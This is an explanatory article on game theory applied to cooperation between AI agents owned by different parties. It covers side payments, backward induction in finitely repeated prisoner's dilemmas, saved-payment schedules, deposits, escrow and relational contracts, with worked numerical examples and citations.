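# Side payments to sustain cooperation among interacting AI agents

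## What is a side payment, and why does cooperation break down when the end is known?

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a side payment is a transfer from one player to another on top of the game's own payoffs. The payer usually makes the transfer conditional on the recipient acting in a certain way, such as cooperating when it would gain by refusing. Side payments are relevant to AI because software agents now act for different people and firms, and two agents with different owners have no common employer who could tell them to help each other.

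*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Mor and Rosenschein, gives an example in which two owners each send an agent onto the internet to collect articles on the same subject. The agents meet and could trade what they have found. Sending a useful packet of information costs $2, sending an empty packet costs $1, and receiving a useful packet is worth $3. In the paper both agents send at once, but the problem is easier to see if they take turns. Suppose agent A goes first and sends a useful packet. If agent B sends a useful packet in return, each agent ends up $1 ahead, but if B sends an empty one, B ends up $2 ahead and A ends up $2 behind. B therefore gains an extra $1 by sending the empty packet, and if A can predict this, it has no reason to send a useful one.

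### A game of two moves

Without the packets, the situation can be modeled as a very short game, which we will call the two-move example. If A stops, each agent gets 2. If A continues, B chooses between sharing, which gives 6 to A and 5 to B, and taking, which gives 0 to A and 7 to B.

Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, which means finding the best last move and reasoning back to the first. B moves last and prefers 7 to 5, so B would take. A would therefore get 0 by continuing and 2 by stopping, so A stops. The agents end with a total of 4 although 11 was available, and each would have preferred the shared outcome. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each player's individually best choice leaves all of them worse off than they could have been.

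The trust game, described by Collins in *Sequential games*, has the same structure. A sender and a receiver start with $10 each. Any money the sender passes on triples before it reaches the receiver, who then decides how much to return. If the sender passes on $5 and gets $7.50 back, the sender finishes with $12.50 and the receiver with $17.50. But a receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, and a sender who foresees this sends nothing, so both stay at $10.

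A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. A strategy is a complete plan, including for moves that may never come up, so a Nash equilibrium can include plans that a player wouldn't carry out. Suppose B plans to take with probability three-quarters and to share otherwise. Continuing would bring A 1.5 on average, so A still stops, and because A stops, B's plan doesn't affect B's payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though B would abandon the plan if it ever got the move. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player gains by departing at any point the game could reach. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Refundable Deposits* that this includes points that arise only after somebody has deviated. In the only such equilibrium of the two-move example, A stops and B would take if given the move. Subgame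 perfection is the right standard for judging promises and threats, since these concern what a player will do at a point that may never come.

B could, for instance, promise to share if A continues, and both would gain if A could believe it. But once A has continued, B prefers 7 to 5 and will break its word. In a commitment problem like this one, a promise would benefit both sides, but its maker will prefer to break it when the time comes. A could try paying B to share, and a large enough bonus can reverse the result. But the offer to pay is also a promise, and after B has shared, A would rather keep the money. This is why it is important that the offer be binding, meaning that a program or a third party carries out the promised transfer once the recipient has met the condition.

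Parilina and Zaccour (2021), in *Payment schemes for sustaining cooperation in dynamic games*, compare such an arrangement to a contract with an operational clause, which sets what each player does, and a financial clause, which sets what each player receives. The financial clause is budget-balanced if the payments only move value among the players, with no outside subsidy and no waste. If A pays B 1 after B has shared, their payoffs change from 6 and 5 to 5 and 6, and the total is still 11. Without this requirement the problem would be easy, because a rich enough donor could always pay B to share. The budget can be required to balance in every period or only over the game as a whole. The looser version lets players hold back some early earnings and pay them out near the end.

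### Fifteen rounds with a known last round

Agents that meet repeatedly can respond to each other's bad behaviour, unlike agents that meet only once, so repeated interaction might be enough to sustain cooperation without payments.

In a prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the repeated example they play fifteen rounds, both know from the start that there are fifteen, and every round pays as follows:

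| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 7 to A, 7 to B | 0 to A, 10 to B |
| **A defects** | 10 to A, 0 to B | 3 to A, 3 to B |

In a single round played on its own, if B cooperates, A gets 10 by defecting and 7 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 3 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gets A 3 more either way, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 3 each.

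With fifteen rounds, a player can threaten to answer any defection by defecting from then on. But no round follows round 15, so the threat can't be carried out there and both players defect. In round 14, a player might threaten to defect in round 15, but it will do that anyway, so the threat has no effect and both defect in round 14 too. The same argument applies to round 13 and each earlier round, back to round 1. Each player ends with 15 × 3 = 45 instead of the 15 × 7 = 105 it would get if both always cooperated.

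Cooperation breaks down backward from the last round. Suppose both agents plan to cooperate for as long as the other does, which would earn each of them 7 points a round, or 105 over 15 rounds. A sees that it can get 108 by cooperating for fourteen rounds and defecting in the last (14 × 7 + 10). If B expects this and also defects in round 15, it gets 101 (14 × 7 + 3). If B instead starts defecting in round 14, it gets 104 (13 × 7 + 10 + 3). A's best response is then to start defecting in round 13. Each step gains 3 points for the agent that takes it, but once defection starts in round 1, each agent ends up with 60 points fewer than if both had cooperated throughout.

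The result holds for any finite number of rounds, not just fifteen, and does not require the stricter notion of equilibrium. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game leads to the non-cooperative outcome in every round. The argument depends on the single round having only one equilibrium, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Salizzoni and colleagues note that when the single round has several, players can sometimes overcome this limitation by making their choice among the final equilibria depend on how everyone behaved earlier.

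### When nobody knows which round is the last

Without a known last round, backward induction has nowhere to start. Suppose that after each round the game goes on with probability δ, and that both players cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good (a strategy called grim trigger). Cooperating throughout is worth 7/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting now brings 10 once and 3 in every later round, or 10 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

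δ ≥ (10 − 7)/(10 − 3) = 3/7, or about 0.43.

A game with that probability of continuing lasts 1.75 rounds on average. So two agents can sustain cooperation in a game that they expect to be over almost at once, as long as no round is ever certain to be the last, and yet they cannot sustain it in a game that they know will run to fifteen. (The same δ can stand for impatience: how much a player values a payoff in the next round relative to one now.)

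*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applies this formula to an experiment in which a human and an AI system play a repeated game with no fixed end. Mutual cooperation gives each player 30, mutual defection gives each 17, and lone defection gives the defector 37, so the threshold is 0.35. The experimenters set δ at 0.8, well above the threshold, which makes cooperation an equilibrium. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

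The general result is the folk theorem, so named because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the game has no end and the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any achievable outcome that gives each player more than it could secure for itself against the worst the others can do. This makes cooperation possible, but not necessarily likely or fair. Because a player can always secure 3 a round by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma above, an average of 7 each qualifies. So does an arrangement in which both cooperate for two rounds and A alone defects in every third, for an average of 8 to A and about 4.7 to B.

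A little doubt can restore cooperation even in a finite game. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. (Common knowledge means that each player knows the number, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit.) Doubt about the other player works too. If A thinks B might be the kind of agent that really does reward cooperation, B has a reason to keep up that reputation even if it is not that kind of agent. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that with an arbitrarily small probability of the right kind of "irrational" opponent, a long finite game can approximate any outcome the folk theorem allows. They also conceded that the result depends on the kind of irrationality one assumes.

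Mor and Rosenschein found that cooperation can also survive a known end when computing takes time. In their model, every comparison an agent makes takes one clock tick. Grim trigger needs one comparison per round. An agent that wants to defect only in the last round must also keep count, which takes another tick, and its partner treats the missed move as a breach. Cooperation is then an equilibrium if its payoff is positive. The result doesn't help with agents that can count rounds without losing a tick, which surely includes most agents anyone would trust with a contract.

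### What people do

People often cooperate for a while even when they know when the interaction will end. In the centipede game, two players take turns at a growing pile of money. On each turn, a player either takes the larger part, which ends the game, or passes. The two-move example is close to the shortest possible version of this game. By backward induction, the first player should take at once. This rarely happened when McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had people play the game in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, the first player took immediately in 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of games in a version with higher stakes. McKelvey and Palfrey explained this by the kind of doubt just described, since a player who thinks there is some small chance of facing an altruist may do well to pass early on. Hu, Lin and colleagues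 (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, list many later experiments that found the same departure from equilibrium with other payoffs, game lengths and kinds of subject.

Inability to reason backwards seems to explain little of it. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, recruited tournament chess players, who stopped at the first move in only 3.9% of centipede games. The same people also played a race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number from a fixed range and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins, so that nothing matters except reasoning back from the end. Not one of those who did this perfectly had stopped at the first move of the centipede game. (An earlier study by Palacios-Huerta and Volij found chess players stopping at once in 69% of games, so the evidence on experts conflicts.)

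As people gain experience, they move slowly towards the predicted breakdown of cooperation. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their subjects learned to cooperate conditionally up to some round and defect after it, and with practice that round gradually moved earlier. In the earlier experiments, average cooperation still rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds, because subjects also learned not to defect haphazardly in the early rounds. On this evidence, an owner whose agent has fifteen deliveries to exchange with a stranger's agent might see cooperation for some time, but would be unwise to count on it in the last few deliveries.

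### What can count as a payment to an AI agent

The payoffs in these games represent whatever motivates the players, which for people in a laboratory is largely cash. For AI agents, "payment" can mean things that work quite differently, so a finding about one may not apply to the others.

In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, reward is a number that the training program computes after the agent acts and uses to make well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. A side payment here means subtracting, say, 3 from A's reward and adding 3 to B's. This changes behaviour over many repetitions, and only during training. Afterwards, the agent acts on what it has learned, and further transfers of reward have no effect on it. Budget balance, which requires that B gain no more than A loses, is optional here because the programmer can add to B's reward without subtracting from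 A's.

A researcher might describe the two-move example to a language model (the text-producing kind of AI system behind chatbots) and tell it to get as many points as it can. The points are part of the text the model reads. They might not be used to train the model, and it might not be able to exchange them for anything. The model may well play as though it wanted the points, but it does so because of the instruction and its earlier training, and a different instruction could remove the effect.

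Money and computing resources are scarce, and they belong to the agent's owner. An agent that buys and sells for a firm can send and receive real money without being better or worse off itself. Computing time differs slightly because the agent may be able to use it directly on its task.

Confusing a payment to an agent's owner with an incentive for the agent leads to mistakes. Suppose B's side gets 5 when B shares and 7 when B takes, and A's owner offers B's owner 3 whenever B shares. Sharing would now bring B's side 8. But if B's developers trained it on a reward that leaves out such payments, B still compares 5 with 7 and takes, even though the payment was large enough and would have arrived. Likewise, a paying agent whose behaviour does not respond to what it spends may offer far more than the cooperation is worth. A transfer motivates an agent only if it affects the agent's behaviour,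 which can be tested by varying the payment and seeing whether the agent's choices change.

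## Can a bonus for continued cooperation stop the breakdown?

Assume for now that agents always make the payments they promise. In the two-move example, suppose A promises at the start to pay B a bonus of x if B shares. B then gets 5 + x by sharing and 7 by taking, so B shares if x is more than 2. A gets 6 − x by continuing and 2 by stopping, so A continues if x is less than 4. Any bonus between 2 and 4 therefore leads B to share and leaves both agents better off than if A had stopped. With a bonus of 3, for instance, A ends with 3 and B with 8.

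Within this range the agents' interests conflict. If A sets the bonus, it will offer slightly more than 2 and keep almost 4. If B sets the bonus, B will ask for slightly less than 4 and finish with almost 9.

In general, a bonus must be larger than the recipient's temptation (what the recipient would gain by defecting) and smaller than the payer's gain from cooperation. If the temptation is larger than the gain, no such bonus exists, and this can happen even when cooperation is best for the pair. Suppose sharing brought A only 3.5 instead of 6. The total would be 8.5, still more than the 7 from taking or the 4 from stopping. But A would gain only 1.5 from B's sharing, and B would want more than 2 to share. The agents could solve this by paying each other. If B pays A 1.5 for continuing and A pays B 2.5 for sharing, A ends with 2.5 and B with 6. If B took instead, it would end with only 5.5,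 because it would still owe A the 1.5 for continuing.

### A bonus in every round

In the repeated example each player is tempted in every round, so the simplest remedy is a bonus in every round. Suppose each player owes the other 3.5 whenever the other cooperates. The payoffs in each round become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 7 to A, 7 to B | 3.5 to A, 6.5 to B |
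| **A defects** | 6.5 to A, 3.5 to B | 3 to A, 3 to B |

If B cooperates, A gets 7 by cooperating and 6.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 3.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Cooperation is now A's best move whatever B does, and the same is true for B.

The payment, p, must be large enough that A does better by cooperating whatever B does. If B cooperates, A owes B p whether or not A cooperates, and A receives p only if it cooperates. A therefore gets 7 + p − p from cooperating and 10 − p from defecting, so it cooperates if p is more than 10 − 7. If B defects, A owes nothing and gets 0 + p from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it cooperates if p is more than 3 − 0. The payment must exceed the larger of these two differences. Here both are 3, but they can differ. If the victim of a lone defector lost 2 instead of getting 0, the second difference would be 5, and a payment of 3.5 would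 be too small.

Backward induction now leads both players to cooperate in every round. Cooperating is their best move in round 15, and for the same reason they cooperate in round 14 and every earlier round. Each ends with 105. As long as both cooperate, their debts cancel and neither has to pay. This works like a fine of 3.5 that a lone defector pays to its victim. The payer's gain doesn't limit how large p can be either, since each player receives as much as it pays.

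Players could also choose the amounts themselves. Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied a game in which each player can offer, before play, to pay the other for cooperating. In theory the players then reach an efficient outcome, and laboratory experiments gave this prediction encouraging support. However, the players may choose smaller payments than the ones above. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* examines games in which the two players have different payoffs. In these games, every pair of payments consistent with cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium produces a coordination game, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Each player will then cooperate only if it expects the other to.

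### A bonus at the end

With a bonus in every round, someone has to check what both players did and settle the accounts fifteen times. Paying a bonus only in round 15, where the breakdown begins, would require this just once, but it wouldn't sustain cooperation in the earlier rounds. Suppose each player owes the other 3.5 for cooperating in round 15, whatever happened before. Both will then cooperate in round 15 even if one of them defected in round 14, so a player has nothing to lose by defecting in round 14. Round 14 becomes the last round in which the players are tempted to defect, and cooperation breaks down backward from there. Each player ends with 14 × 3 + 7 = 49, only 4 more than with no bonus.

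The bonus works much better if any earlier defection cancels it. It can then sustain cooperation in all fifteen rounds, even though it applies only to the last. If a player defects in round 14, round 15 becomes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and both players defect. Over those two rounds, a player therefore gets 7 + 7 = 14 by continuing to cooperate and 10 + 3 = 13 by defecting in round 14. The corresponding totals are 21 and 16 from round 13 onward, and 105 and 52 from round 1.

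A defection has to cancel both players' bonuses, not just the defector's. Suppose A defects in round 14 and loses only its own bonus. B can still earn 3.5 by cooperating in round 15, so B cooperates. A defects again and gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. A therefore gains by defecting, with 16.5 over the last two rounds instead of 14.

Once the bonus is large enough to secure cooperation in round 15, increasing it has no further effect. The two bonuses cancel when both players cooperate, so even with a bonus of 7, a player in round 14 would still get 14 in total by cooperating and 13 by defecting. Defecting gains 3 immediately but loses cooperation in round 15, which is worth 7 − 3 = 4. If a lone defector got 12 instead of 10, the immediate gain would be 5, and no mutual bonus confined to round 15 would be enough. The players would need bonuses in both of the last two rounds, each large enough to outweigh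 the gain of 5. A player in round 13 would then get 21 by cooperating and 12 + 3 + 3 = 18 by defecting.

A smaller bonus can sometimes sustain more cooperation than a larger one. In the variant where the victim of a lone defector loses 2, suppose each player owes the other 4 for cooperating in round 15, whatever happened in earlier rounds. If B cooperates in round 15, A gets 7 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Round 15 is now a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. The players can therefore credibly threaten to defect in round 15 if anyone defects earlier, and this threat sustains cooperation in round 14. With a bonus of 6, cooperating in round 15 would be best whatever the other player did, so the threat would no longer be credible. The smaller bonus is risky, though, because it works only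 if each player expects the other to cooperate.

### Saving up for the last round

Mutual bonuses can't increase what a player receives for cooperating to the end, since each player pays out as much as it gets. Players can create a real reward by holding back some of their earlier earnings, which is the idea behind Parilina and Zaccour's payment schemes. Suppose a mediator (a third party or program that both players trust) collects the players' earnings and pays them out on a schedule the players agreed on in advance. If a player defects, the schedule ends and the players stop cooperating.

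A schedule is feasible if the payments in each round don't exceed that round's earnings plus the mediator's savings. It is efficient if the players eventually receive everything they have earned. It is stable against individual deviation if, in every round, a player that keeps cooperating can expect at least as much as it would get by defecting now.

In the repeated example, a player that defects in round 15 gets 10, so its payment for cooperating in that round must be at least 10. A player that defects in round 14 gets 10 and then 3, so the last two payments must total at least 13, and a payment of 3 in round 14 is enough. Each earlier round also requires a payment of 3. But the players together earn only 14 in round 15, and their final payments total 20, so the mediator must have saved 6 by then, or 3 from each player.

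The lowest stable payments add up to 52 per player, although each player earns 105. Parilina and Zaccour offer two ways of paying out the other 53. The mediator can hold it all until the last round, or it can save only what later payments require:

| | Each of rounds 1–13 | Round 14 | Round 15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest stable payments | 3 | 3 | 10 | 52 |
| Remainder paid at the end | 3 | 3 | 63 | 105 |
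| Smallest possible savings | 7 | 4 | 10 | 105 |

Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2025), in *An efficient payment scheme for sustaining cooperation in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, calculated the schedule that sets aside the least money for this game. Each player receives its usual 7 for thirteen rounds, gives up 3 in round 14, and gets the 3 back in round 15. Their earlier paper, *Payment schemes for finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, left most of the money until the end, which they now consider rather extreme. Timing can matter to a firm that needs the revenue from one project to pay for another.

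If the players are impatient and value a payoff in the next round at 80% of the same payoff now, the schedule pays 7 in each of the first thirteen rounds, 4.6 in round 14 and 10 in round 15. The mediator holds back only 2.4 in round 14 because the model assumes that savings earn a return that exactly offsets the players' impatience, so 2.4 grows to 3 by round 15.

Salizzoni and colleagues produce the same pattern of payments with voluntary deposits. Each player receives its earnings directly and decides after each round whether to hand over a deposit. It gets its deposits back at the end unless it was the first to deviate. In the repeated example (with patient players), a deposit of 3 after round 14 leaves a player with 4 for that round and 10 for the next, as in the table. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the refund at the end can never be smaller than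 the last-round temptation, no matter how long the game is or how patient the players are. The deposits earn no interest, so the cheapest plan is to collect them as late as possible.

### How many rounds the players need

A payment scheme works only if the players have time to save. In the repeated example, a player can save at most 7 − 3 = 4 in a round, because it must keep at least 3 of the 7 it receives. Each player needs savings of 3 for the last round, so one earlier round is enough and the shortest workable game has two rounds. More generally, if each player gets a from mutual cooperation, d from mutual defection and b from defecting alone, patient players need at least (b − d)/(a − d) rounds. In the example, this is 7/4, which rounds up to 2.

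The game must be longer when cooperation brings only a small advantage. In one of Parilina and Zaccour's examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 12, mutual defection gives each 11, and a player who defects alone gets 15. A player can save only 1 per round but needs 3 for the last round, so even perfectly patient players need four rounds. If they are at all impatient, they need more. In a five-round game, they must value a payoff in the next round at least 89% as much as the same payoff now. In a nine-round game, the minimum is 78%.

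The same method applies when the payoffs change over time. Parilina and Zaccour model three countries whose emissions build up a shared stock of pollution. With only two periods of decisions, the lowest stable payments in the first period total about 323, but the countries together earn only about 310, so no scheme is possible. Three periods are also too few, but four or more are enough. With five periods, the largest shortfall is in the fourth, when the payments exceed the countries' earnings by 29. The savings therefore have to be ready before the end, so a bonus paid only on completion could come too late in a game like this.

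### Forgiving a first defection

The schedules above rely on grim trigger, under which a single mistake leads to permanent defection. If one agent defects by accident in round 1, each player gets 3 instead of 7 in all fourteen remaining rounds, a loss of 56. Parilina and colleagues therefore also consider limited retaliation, under which both players defect for a fixed number of rounds after a first defection and then return to cooperation. After a second defection, they defect permanently.

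The retaliation must last long enough to make the first defection unprofitable. One round is enough in this game, since 10 + 3 is less than 7 + 7. It must also end early enough for the betrayed player to want to cooperate again. With one round left, that player would do better by defecting (10 instead of 7). With two rounds left, it gets 14 if both cooperate, but only 10 + 3 = 13 if it defects at once. After a defection in round 1, the retaliation can therefore last from 1 to 12 rounds. Parilina and colleagues use the longest permitted period in their calculations, so the retaliation always ends after round 13 and the players cooperate again in rounds 14 and 15.

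Forgiveness makes round 12 a tempting time to defect. A player that defects in round 12 gets 10, suffers one round of retaliation and returns to cooperation, for a total of 10 + 3 + 7 + 7 = 27. A player that waits until round 13 defects too late to be forgiven and gets 10 + 3 + 3 = 16. The lowest stable payment for round 12 therefore rises from 3 to 11. Parilina and colleagues' efficient schedule pays 7 in each of the first ten rounds, then 3, 11, 7, 4 and 10 in the last five.

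The players may not need this more complicated schedule. Under the simpler one (7 for thirteen rounds, then 4 and 10), a player in round 12 still has 28 to come, which is more than 27. But a forgiven player gets 27 only if it cooperates to the end. If it defected again in round 15 while its partner cooperated, it would get 30. Only the schedule with the payment of 11 would deter that plan, because it leaves 32 to come.

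This possibility points to a weakness in limited retaliation. The payments apply only if nobody has ever defected, so after a breach the players have no special reason to cooperate in round 15. Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, study limited retaliation without payments and look only for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a stated amount by departing from its strategy. They also let the players differ in temptation and patience. The defector's temptation and patience determine how long the retaliation must last, and the betrayed player's determine how many rounds must remain afterward.

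When punishment is milder, deterring defection generally takes a larger payment. In a public goods game with eight players, Salizzoni and colleagues let some players keep cooperating after a defection instead of having everyone stop. The defector then benefits from their contributions, so the refund has to be larger. The 2025 paper similarly finds that forgiveness requires a longer game, with a minimum of 6 rounds under limited retaliation compared with 2 under grim trigger.

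The figure of 6 seems to be one too high. In a five-round game, the lowest stable payments under limited retaliation are 3, 11, 3, 3 and 10. Each player saves 4 in round 1, which covers the 11 in round 2, and saves another 8 in rounds 3 and 4, which more than covers the 10 in round 5. The paper's general condition is sufficient for a scheme to exist, but this example suggests it isn't necessary.

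Equation 37 in the paper contains a misprint. Parilina and colleagues state their condition for limited retaliation in two forms. For this game, the form in Proposition 1 compares 12 with 2.5. The other form compares a function of the game's length with a threshold. Equation 37 uses this second form but prints the values from the first. The correct values are 1 − 2/13, or about 0.846, for the function and 3/7, or about 0.429, for the threshold. The misprint does not affect the conclusion that a scheme exists for fifteen rounds.

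### What the agents must know and be able to rely on

These calculations assume that everyone knows the payoffs. The final payment of 10 equals what a lone defector would get, so a small error can undo the arrangement. If lone defection really paid 11, both players would defect in round 15, and cooperation would break down back to round 1. A safer schedule would pay 3 in round 14 and 11 in round 15, which would still work if lone defection paid up to 1 point more than expected. Salizzoni and colleagues recommend a margin of this kind, although it requires players to put up money earlier.

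The mediator must also be able to tell whether a player has cooperated. In the exchange of articles, an empty packet is easy to recognize, but an agent might send a worthless packet that looks useful. If nobody noticed, the agent could defect in every round and still collect its bonus. Owners who cannot check the quality of what they receive therefore cannot rely on these schedules alone.

The bonus also works only if the players cannot make a new bargain after a breach. Suppose A defects in round 14 and then proposes that they restore the bonus for round 15. B would get 7 by agreeing and 3 by refusing, so it has a good reason to agree. But if A expects B to agree, it can get 10 + 7 = 17 by defecting in round 14 and only 14 by cooperating, so the bonus no longer deters it. Parilina and Zaccour assume that the players stop cooperating after a breach, and they leave open when the other players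 would want to punish a defector.

Finally, the players depend on whoever holds their savings. Just before the last round, the mediator still holds 6 points under the schedule with the smallest savings. If the mediator instead keeps the remainder until the end, it holds 112 points, and the players lose them all if it fails to pay.

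## Will the agent that promised the bonus pay it?

So far, we have assumed that the agents make the payments they promise. We can drop this assumption by adding a third move to the two-move example. A promises B a bonus of 2.5 for sharing, and after B shares, A decides whether to pay.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 2 | 2 |
| A continues, B takes | 0 | 7 |
| A continues, B shares, A pays | 3.5 | 7.5 |
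| A continues, B shares, A keeps the money | 6 | 5 |

At the last move, A gets 6 if it keeps the bonus and 3.5 if it pays, so it keeps the bonus. B foresees this and takes, because taking gives it 7 and continuing would give it 5. A foresees that B will take, so it stops. Both agents end with 2, just as they did without the promise. The promise has only moved the commitment problem from B to A. Offering a larger bonus doesn't help, because A also gains more by keeping it.

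Economists call this a hold-up problem. One party bears a cost for another's benefit, and the other then has no reason to pay in full. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, study an extreme case in which a buyer can get the full benefit of a seller's investment without paying. If payment comes only after the investment is complete, the seller invests nothing. The buyer can see exactly what the seller has done, but neither can prove it to a court. B is in the seller's position if A knows that B has shared but nobody with power over A's money does.

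### Paying in advance or in instalments

A could pay the 2.5 when it continues, before B moves. B would then get 7.5 by sharing and 9.5 by taking, so B would take and A would end with −2.5, which is 4.5 less than if it had stopped. Paying in advance therefore moves the risk from B to A and makes it larger, because if B shared and A then failed to pay, B would end up 2 worse off than if it had taken.

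Instalments reduce the amount at risk. Suppose B can split what it shares into ten equal parts, each of which costs B 0.2 and brings A 0.6, and A pays 0.25 after each part. B then risks only 0.2 at a time. But once A has the tenth part, it has no further deliveries to lose, so it keeps the last 0.25. B foresees this and withholds the tenth part, which leaves A with no reason to pay for the ninth, and so on back to the first. Agents that reason this way gain nothing from instalments. Instalments still help an agent that is willing to take a chance on its partner, because it risks only a tenth as much at a time.

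Pitchford and Snyder avoid this problem by making the end uncertain. After each instalment and repayment, the relationship breaks down with some fixed probability. The buyer repays because the seller would stop investing if it didn't. By cheating, the buyer could save the price of the latest instalment but lose the value of all the later ones. As the project nears completion, the buyer has less left to lose, so the instalments have to shrink.

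In a numerical example, an investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer, so the best total investment is 1, which produces a net gain of 1. The chance of a breakdown after each instalment is 10%. The model's formula gives a first instalment of about 0.20, followed by 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. The first instalment secures 70% of the possible gain, and the first five secure 91%. The largest instalment comes first, contrary to the usual advice to start small with a stranger. That advice makes sense when the parties are still finding out whom they are dealing with, but in this model each already knows the other's incentives exactly.

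### When the relationship enforces the promise

A relational contract is an agreement that the parties keep because the relationship is worth more to them than they would gain by breaking it. Suppose A and B play the three-move game repeatedly with no known end, and after any breach A stops in every later game. If A always pays a bonus of p, it gets 6 − p per game. If it keeps the money once, it gets 6 in that game and 2 in every later one. With δ again standing for patience, A pays when

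(6 − p)/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 6 − p ≥ 6 − 4δ, or δ ≥ p/4. For a bonus of 2.5, δ must be at least 0.625.

The same condition means that A can't credibly promise more than 4δ. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) finds a similar limit in a much more general setting, where self-enforcement restricts the compensation a party can promise. It also shows that the best relational contract can often be stationary, offering the same terms in every period. When the payer can't observe effort directly, the best contract uses just two levels of pay.

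Repetition affects B as well. If B takes, it gets 7 once and 2 in every later game, whereas by sharing it gets 5 + p every time. B therefore shares when δ ≥ (2 − p)/5, provided that it expects A to pay. The two conditions pull in opposite directions:

| Bonus | A pays if δ is at least | B shares if δ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.625 | 0 |

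In a single game, a bonus of 1 would be too small to stop B from taking. When the game is repeated, a bonus of 1 is better than a bonus of 2.5, because it sustains cooperation whenever δ is at least 0.25. If δ is 0.4 or more, the agents don't need a bonus at all.

If the agents know which game is the last, a relational contract fails by the same backward induction as in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents won't cooperate in the last game whatever happened before it, so A loses nothing by withholding the bonus in the game before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first game. This is a problem because the bonus was meant for games with a known end. A relational contract seems to enforce the bonus only in games without a known end, where the agents could often cooperate without a bonus.

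The exception is a long-lived payer that deals with a series of short-lived partners. Suppose A plays each game with a different B, and every new B can see whether A paid the earlier ones. Each B plays only once, so it will share only for a bonus of more than 2. A has a reputation to lose, so it still pays if δ is at least p/4, as long as its own business has no known end. But B has to judge A's prospects correctly. If A's owner plans to close the business after this game, A's δ is effectively zero, and B may have no way of finding out.

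### Taking the payment out of A's hands

If A's reputation isn't enough to ensure that it pays, somebody else has to control the payment. The main ways of arranging this differ in what the enforcer must be able to verify, who could still cheat, and how much money they tie up.

| | What the enforcer must establish | Who could still cheat | Money tied up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | That B shared | The holder; B, by delivering something worthless | The bonus, until the holder has checked |
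| Deposit that A forfeits on breach | That B shared and A didn't pay | The holder; B, by denying that A paid | More than the bonus, but reusable |
| Program that transfers the money | That B shared, in a form the program can read | Whoever controls the program or its data | The bonus, unless the program can draw on A's earnings |
| Court or platform | That A made the promise and B met the condition | A, by hiding its money; a biased judge | Nothing in advance |

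With escrow, A gives 2.5 to an escrow holder before B moves. The holder pays it to B if B shares and returns it to A if B takes. A has nothing left to decide after B's move, so the game has only two moves again and B shares.

Some arrangements called "self-enforcing" depend on escrow or something equivalent. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) defines a self-enforcing transfer equilibrium, in which players commit before play to payments that go through only if the recipient sticks to its prescribed strategy. The payments must be large enough to stop recipients from deviating, and no payer may promise more than it could lose from the deviations it is paying to prevent. The payer can't back out after the recipient has complied, and Liu and colleagues note that the money could equally be in escrow. However, a player might withdraw its offer and also change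 its own move, and they prove that in some two-player games no payment plan can protect the best outcome against this. They therefore add a mediator that makes both the payments and the prescribed strategies binding.

With a deposit, unlike escrow, A still pays the bonus itself. The deposit must be larger than 2.5, or A would rather lose it than pay. For a single bonus, a deposit therefore ties up more money than escrow, since A also needs the 2.5. But a deposit of 3 can back a hundred bonuses in succession, because A gets it back or leaves it in place after each payment.

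B could put down the deposit instead. If B forfeits 2.5 by taking, it gets 4.5 from taking and 5 from sharing, so it shares. A then doesn't need to promise a bonus, and ends with 6 while B ends with 5. Salizzoni and colleagues' refundable deposits also work by making the player who is tempted to defect put up the money. B does worse than it would with the bonus, which would have left it with 7.5. A also has a reason to accuse B falsely if A receives the forfeited deposit.

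A program can carry out a transfer only if the payer has the money. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a game in which two language-model agents cross a board of coloured squares and pay for each move with a chip of the matching colour. In one version, an agent can promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves. It may later refuse to pay or have run out of chips, and Wyse and colleagues count how often such promises fail.

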